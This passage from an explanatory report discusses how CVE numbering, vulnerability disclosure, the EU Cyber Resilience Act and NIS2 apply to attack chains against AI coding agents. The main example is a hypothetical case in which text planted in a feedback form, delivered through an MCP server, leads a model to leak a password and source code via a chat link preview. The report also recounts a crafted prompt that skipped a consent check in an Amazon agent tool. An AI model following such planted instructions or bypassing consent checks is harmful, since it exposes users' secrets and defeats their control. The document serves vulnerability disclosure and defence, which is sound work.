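MITRE also runs a CNA of last resort, which accepts a finder's request for a CVE number if the vendor isn't a CNA and either won't request one or can't be reached. It can also assign a number after a valid dispute with a vendor that is a CNA. It doesn't coordinate disclosure, and it publishes no record until the flaw is public. Finders may have to wait for a number. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues at CNAs of last resort, especially for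 incomplete reports and for projects with no obvious CNA.

Anthropic became a CNA for its own software on 28 July 2026, as Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. VulnCheck had assigned the CVE number for the Slack preview leak a year earlier. Someone who found a similar leak in Anthropic's software today would have to ask Anthropic for a number first. A vendor loses that priority if it accepts requests only under terms that restrict assigning and publishing numbers, so a finder should read the terms before using a vendor's reporting form.

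### Which product the record can name

A CVE record must list a product, so when every step in a chain works as intended, the most useful rules are those on default settings. Under these rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should treat a default as a vulnerability if it has surprising or poorly documented effects on security, or if it allows direct exploitation. The CNA may decide otherwise if the default is well documented and widely known. It should not treat a well-documented settings change by an authorised user as a vulnerability.

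Applied to the four-party case, the rules point to the editor.

| Step | Product | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posts a link with previews on | Editor | A vulnerability, because the default has a surprising effect |
| The platform fetches the link | Chat platform | Probably not, if it documents previews and how to turn them off |
| The model follows the planted text | Model | Probably not, because getting past an imperfect defence doesn't normally count |
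| The server returns a stranger's feedback | MCP server | Not a vulnerability, because returning feedback is its purpose |
| The programmer connects the server | None | Not a vulnerability, if the documentation explains the risk |

Another rule supports this result. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functionality, the CNA gives each its own number if there was a secure way to use it, and otherwise assigns a single number to them all. The chat platform lets apps turn previews off, so each editor that leaves them on should have its own number. The rule also fits OX Security's cases, where the numbers went to applications that could have used the official MCP SDKs safely by fixing the command in advance.

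A CNA assigns separate numbers to flaws that are "independently fixable", meaning that someone could repair one without repairing the other. Flaws share a number if they depend on each other completely or if the CNA is unsure. In the rules' example, a program that writes past the end of its memory only after miscalculating a size has one vulnerability.

This test doesn't clearly settle how many vulnerabilities a composed chain contains. The editor's maker and the chat platform can each turn off previews without the other, which suggests two, but either change stops the automatic leak, which suggests one. The best solution is probably to assign one number to the editor's default and explain the other steps in the description. The rules leave such cases to the CNA's judgement and advise it to assign a number if it still can't decide.

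The GitHub leak is a harder case because the owner chose the broad token and the server did as instructed. A finder could argue that leaving lockdown mode off by default is insecure, but GitHub documents the mode and could reply that most public projects need to read outsiders' reports.

A vulnerability number is much easier to get when an attack defeats a protection that the product is supposed to provide. A record from August 2026, reproduced in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, concerns an Amazon tool that lets agents run Python code after a person consents. An attacker could use a crafted prompt to skip the consent request by passing a setting through a second tool. Although the attack used a prompt, it plainly defeated a consent check that belonged to one company. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5.

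Record-keepers are also reluctant to name models. NVIDIA argues that when malicious code runs while a model loads, any CVE number belongs to the framework that loaded the model. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get CVE numbers. The working group behind the playbook emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use models.

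### What a record with one product leaves out

Like the record for the Slack server, a CVE record that names only the editor doesn't warn users of other products with the same default. It also doesn't warn the chat platform's administrators, who may be able to turn previews off. The CNA can mention the platform in the description, but software that matches records to installed products may ignore the description.

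At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for records that better show how vulnerabilities combine into attack paths. Such records would help with chains of recognised flaws, but most of the steps in the four-party case would have no record to connect. GCVE (2026), a decentralised system for publishing vulnerabilities, is drafting a way for the community to propose updates to existing CVE records. A finder might eventually use this process to add the missing steps.

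The editor's maker can also dispute the record. The dispute policy's examples include a vendor's belief that its technology "is behaving as intended." If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the record can remain public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation, but it can also be rejected. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 126 records from 2023 that were still in dispute and 17 that CNAs had rejected after a dispute. For 2024 the figures were 105 and 82. Even so, runZero reads the tag as a sign of disagreement, not of certain rejection.

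Board members disagreed about how to handle permanently disputed records. Some wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision, while others preferred to show both views. For a composed chain, showing both views may be most accurate, since the dispute is often about responsibility rather than the facts.

### Finding agent chains in the CVE records

Even a published record can be hard to find. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reports that a search of the CVE database for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026.

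| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 119 |
| After removing duplicates and reserved or rejected entries | 108 |
| After removing other meanings of "MCP", such as terms from chip packaging | 36 |
| After removing passing mentions of the protocol | 28 |
| After removing incomplete or unconfirmed entries | 24 |

Records that mention MCP only in passing could include composed chains. This filter might well remove the record for the four-party attack if that record named the editor and mentioned MCP only as the route for the planted text.

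The labels on the 24 remaining records are no better suited to chains. He and colleagues assign each flaw to one kind of component: 11 to servers, eight to clients and five to SDKs. One server flaw was in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server passed text into commands without checking it. He and colleagues explain that an attacker could supply that text through prompt injection, but their dataset lists the flaw as command injection in a server. Someone searching the labels for attacks that begin with prompt injection would miss it.

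The snapshot also omits flaws that are clearly about MCP, including the Slack preview leak (CVE-2025-34072) and CVE-2025-49596, a critical flaw in MCP Inspector that He and colleagues discuss in their paper. These omissions are hard to reconcile with their statement that they kept all the high-severity cases known from public advisories. They had two researchers review 30 of the excluded records, but that check can't find records that the original search missed.

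He and colleagues rate 21 of the 24 flaws as critical or high and attribute 18 to poor input checking. These figures cover only flaws that got CVE records, so they can't show how common composed chains are. The researchers call the dataset an early snapshot and have continued to add to it.

### Repairs by other owners and operators

If the editor's maker and the chat platform both refuse, the other two owners can still make the attack less likely to succeed, mainly through a more resistant model. A vendor that refuses to change its product may still agree to document the danger, as deepset did.

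When a vendor refuses to fix a shared component, the makers of downstream products can still protect their own users, as LiteLLM and Bisheng did after OX Security's reports. Fixing the component itself saves each of them that work. In an example from He and colleagues, the TypeScript SDK lacked protection against DNS rebinding, a trick that lets a malicious web page reach programs on the visitor's computer. The SDK's maintainers turned the protection on in version 1.24.0, and downstream projects got it by updating.

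Operators, the companies that run agents, can often act the same day because they decide which tools to connect. The company in the four-party case has several choices.

| Change | What it prevents | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read feedback in a session without access to the code | Theft of the password and the source code | The programmer has to switch sessions |
| Keep the password outside the project folder | Theft of the password | The source code can still leak |
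| Turn off previews where the agent posts | The automatic leak | The platform must allow it, and a colleague can still click |
| Block the agent's own web requests | Nothing in this attack, because the platform makes the request | The agent can't look things up |

The separate session is the best of these because it doesn't depend on any vendor. He and colleagues also recommend disabling powerful tools that nobody uses and logging every tool call with its inputs. A log wouldn't stop the theft, but it would show the company which password to change.

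These repairs protect only operators who hear about the attack, and they are easy to undo. A new programmer might reconnect the feedback server to the code editor without knowing why a colleague had separated them. A public record that lists the settings to change can help. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial for AI companies that find flaws in other products, suggests asking what customers can do besides waiting for new code. Any finder could include the answer in a request for a CVE number.

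### Publishing without a repair

A vendor that describes an attack as intended behaviour has a weak case for secrecy, because it doesn't plan to fix anything. Without publication, most operators won't know to change their settings, and the makers of similar products won't know to check their own. Publication also lets the finder take the CVE request to a Root without a formal appeal.

A finder who waits for a repair may wait indefinitely, even when the flaw is in ordinary code. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in open-source software and publishes the details once a set disclosure period ends. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have repaired some flaws without telling Anthropic. But a finder who published only after a confirmed repair would have withheld the details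 of most of these vulnerabilities.

The main argument against publishing is that it helps attackers while users have no update to install. This is a serious concern for agent chains because the attacker may need only a paragraph of text. In the four-party case, anyone who can fill in the feedback form could copy a published attack. The same attack might also work against other editors whose makers have had no warning. Many operators will never read the announcement.

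Publishing is easier to justify if users can protect themselves, and in a composed chain they often can. Disconnecting one tool may be enough, an option the owner of a phone with a faulty chip doesn't have. The case for publishing is weaker when the potential victims don't control the settings. In the invoice example, a customer whose invoices might leak can't change how the company's agents work together. A finder who knows which company is exposed should contact it before publishing.

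If the editor's maker and the chat platform both refuse, the finder should publish. The announcement should give the steps, the versions tested, the settings that stop the attack and the vendors' reasons for refusing. It can leave out the planted text. A CVE record needs a public reference with enough information to identify the flaw, but that doesn't have to include a working attack. Before publishing, the finder should warn the makers of other editors that failed the same test. The finder may also want to send the refusing vendors the draft and the publication date, in case either reconsiders.

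### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

A manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and normally also to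 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A finder's demonstration doesn't trigger these duties. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

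A composed chain falls under the reporting duty only if at least one of its products has a vulnerability of its own. *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes the duty as covering a vulnerability "contained in" the manufacturer's product, and a flaw that arises only from combining products isn't contained in any one of them. The Act's definition covers "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product, so it doesn't require a coding error, and the editor's preview default could reasonably count. If criminals used that default, the maker might have to report it within 24 hours, even though it had told the finder that the behaviour was intended.

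The duty to report severe incidents may cover some of these chains. The Act's definition of a product-related incident includes events that harm the product's ability to keep data confidential. A large data theft through the editor might qualify, even if the companies still disagreed about which product was vulnerable.

The Act also requires a manufacturer to tell a component's maintainer about vulnerabilities found in that component. This duty is separate from reporting attacks to the authorities, and it starts with the main group of duties in December 2027. Under the Commission's non-binding July 2026 guidance, as summarised in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must notify the authorities of an exploited flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Otherwise, notifying the authorities is voluntary, but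 the manufacturer must still deal with the flaw and tell the maintainer.

This duty would cover a flaw in an MCP SDK that the editor's maker had built into the editor. It probably wouldn't require the maker to contact the chat platform, which is a separate service, or the developer of the feedback server, which the customer connected. The duty therefore doesn't cover a chain in which no component is defective, although the owners of those components are the people who most need to talk to each other.

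The Act's rules on product design may matter more from December 2027, when products will have to meet its security requirements under conditions that manufacturers can reasonably foresee. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes "interaction with other systems". Once a finder has published the preview attack, an editor's maker would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. Until then, Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) expect in *Get Ready* that the reporting duties will increase pressure on companies to fix flaws and tell customers about them.

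### National coordinators under NIS2

Article 12(1) of NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires each member state to designate a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) to coordinate vulnerability disclosure. Either the finder or the vendor can ask this team to act as an intermediary before an attack happens. The team's tasks include finding and contacting the organisations concerned, negotiating publication dates and managing vulnerabilities that affect several organisations.

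The provision suits composed chains better than the Act's reporting duties do, because it refers to "potentially vulnerable" products and services. The finder doesn't need to prove which product is at fault or wait for a real attack, and the provision can cover a hosted chat platform. A coordinator could still decline the case if it saw no vulnerability.

In the four-party case, the finder could ask a national coordinator to bring the editor's maker and the chat platform into the same discussion. Each would then have to explain its refusal in front of the other, which is harder than telling the finder separately that the repair is someone else's job. But Article 12 doesn't give the coordinator power to order a repair, so the finder should agree on a date after which publication will go ahead even if nothing has been repaired.
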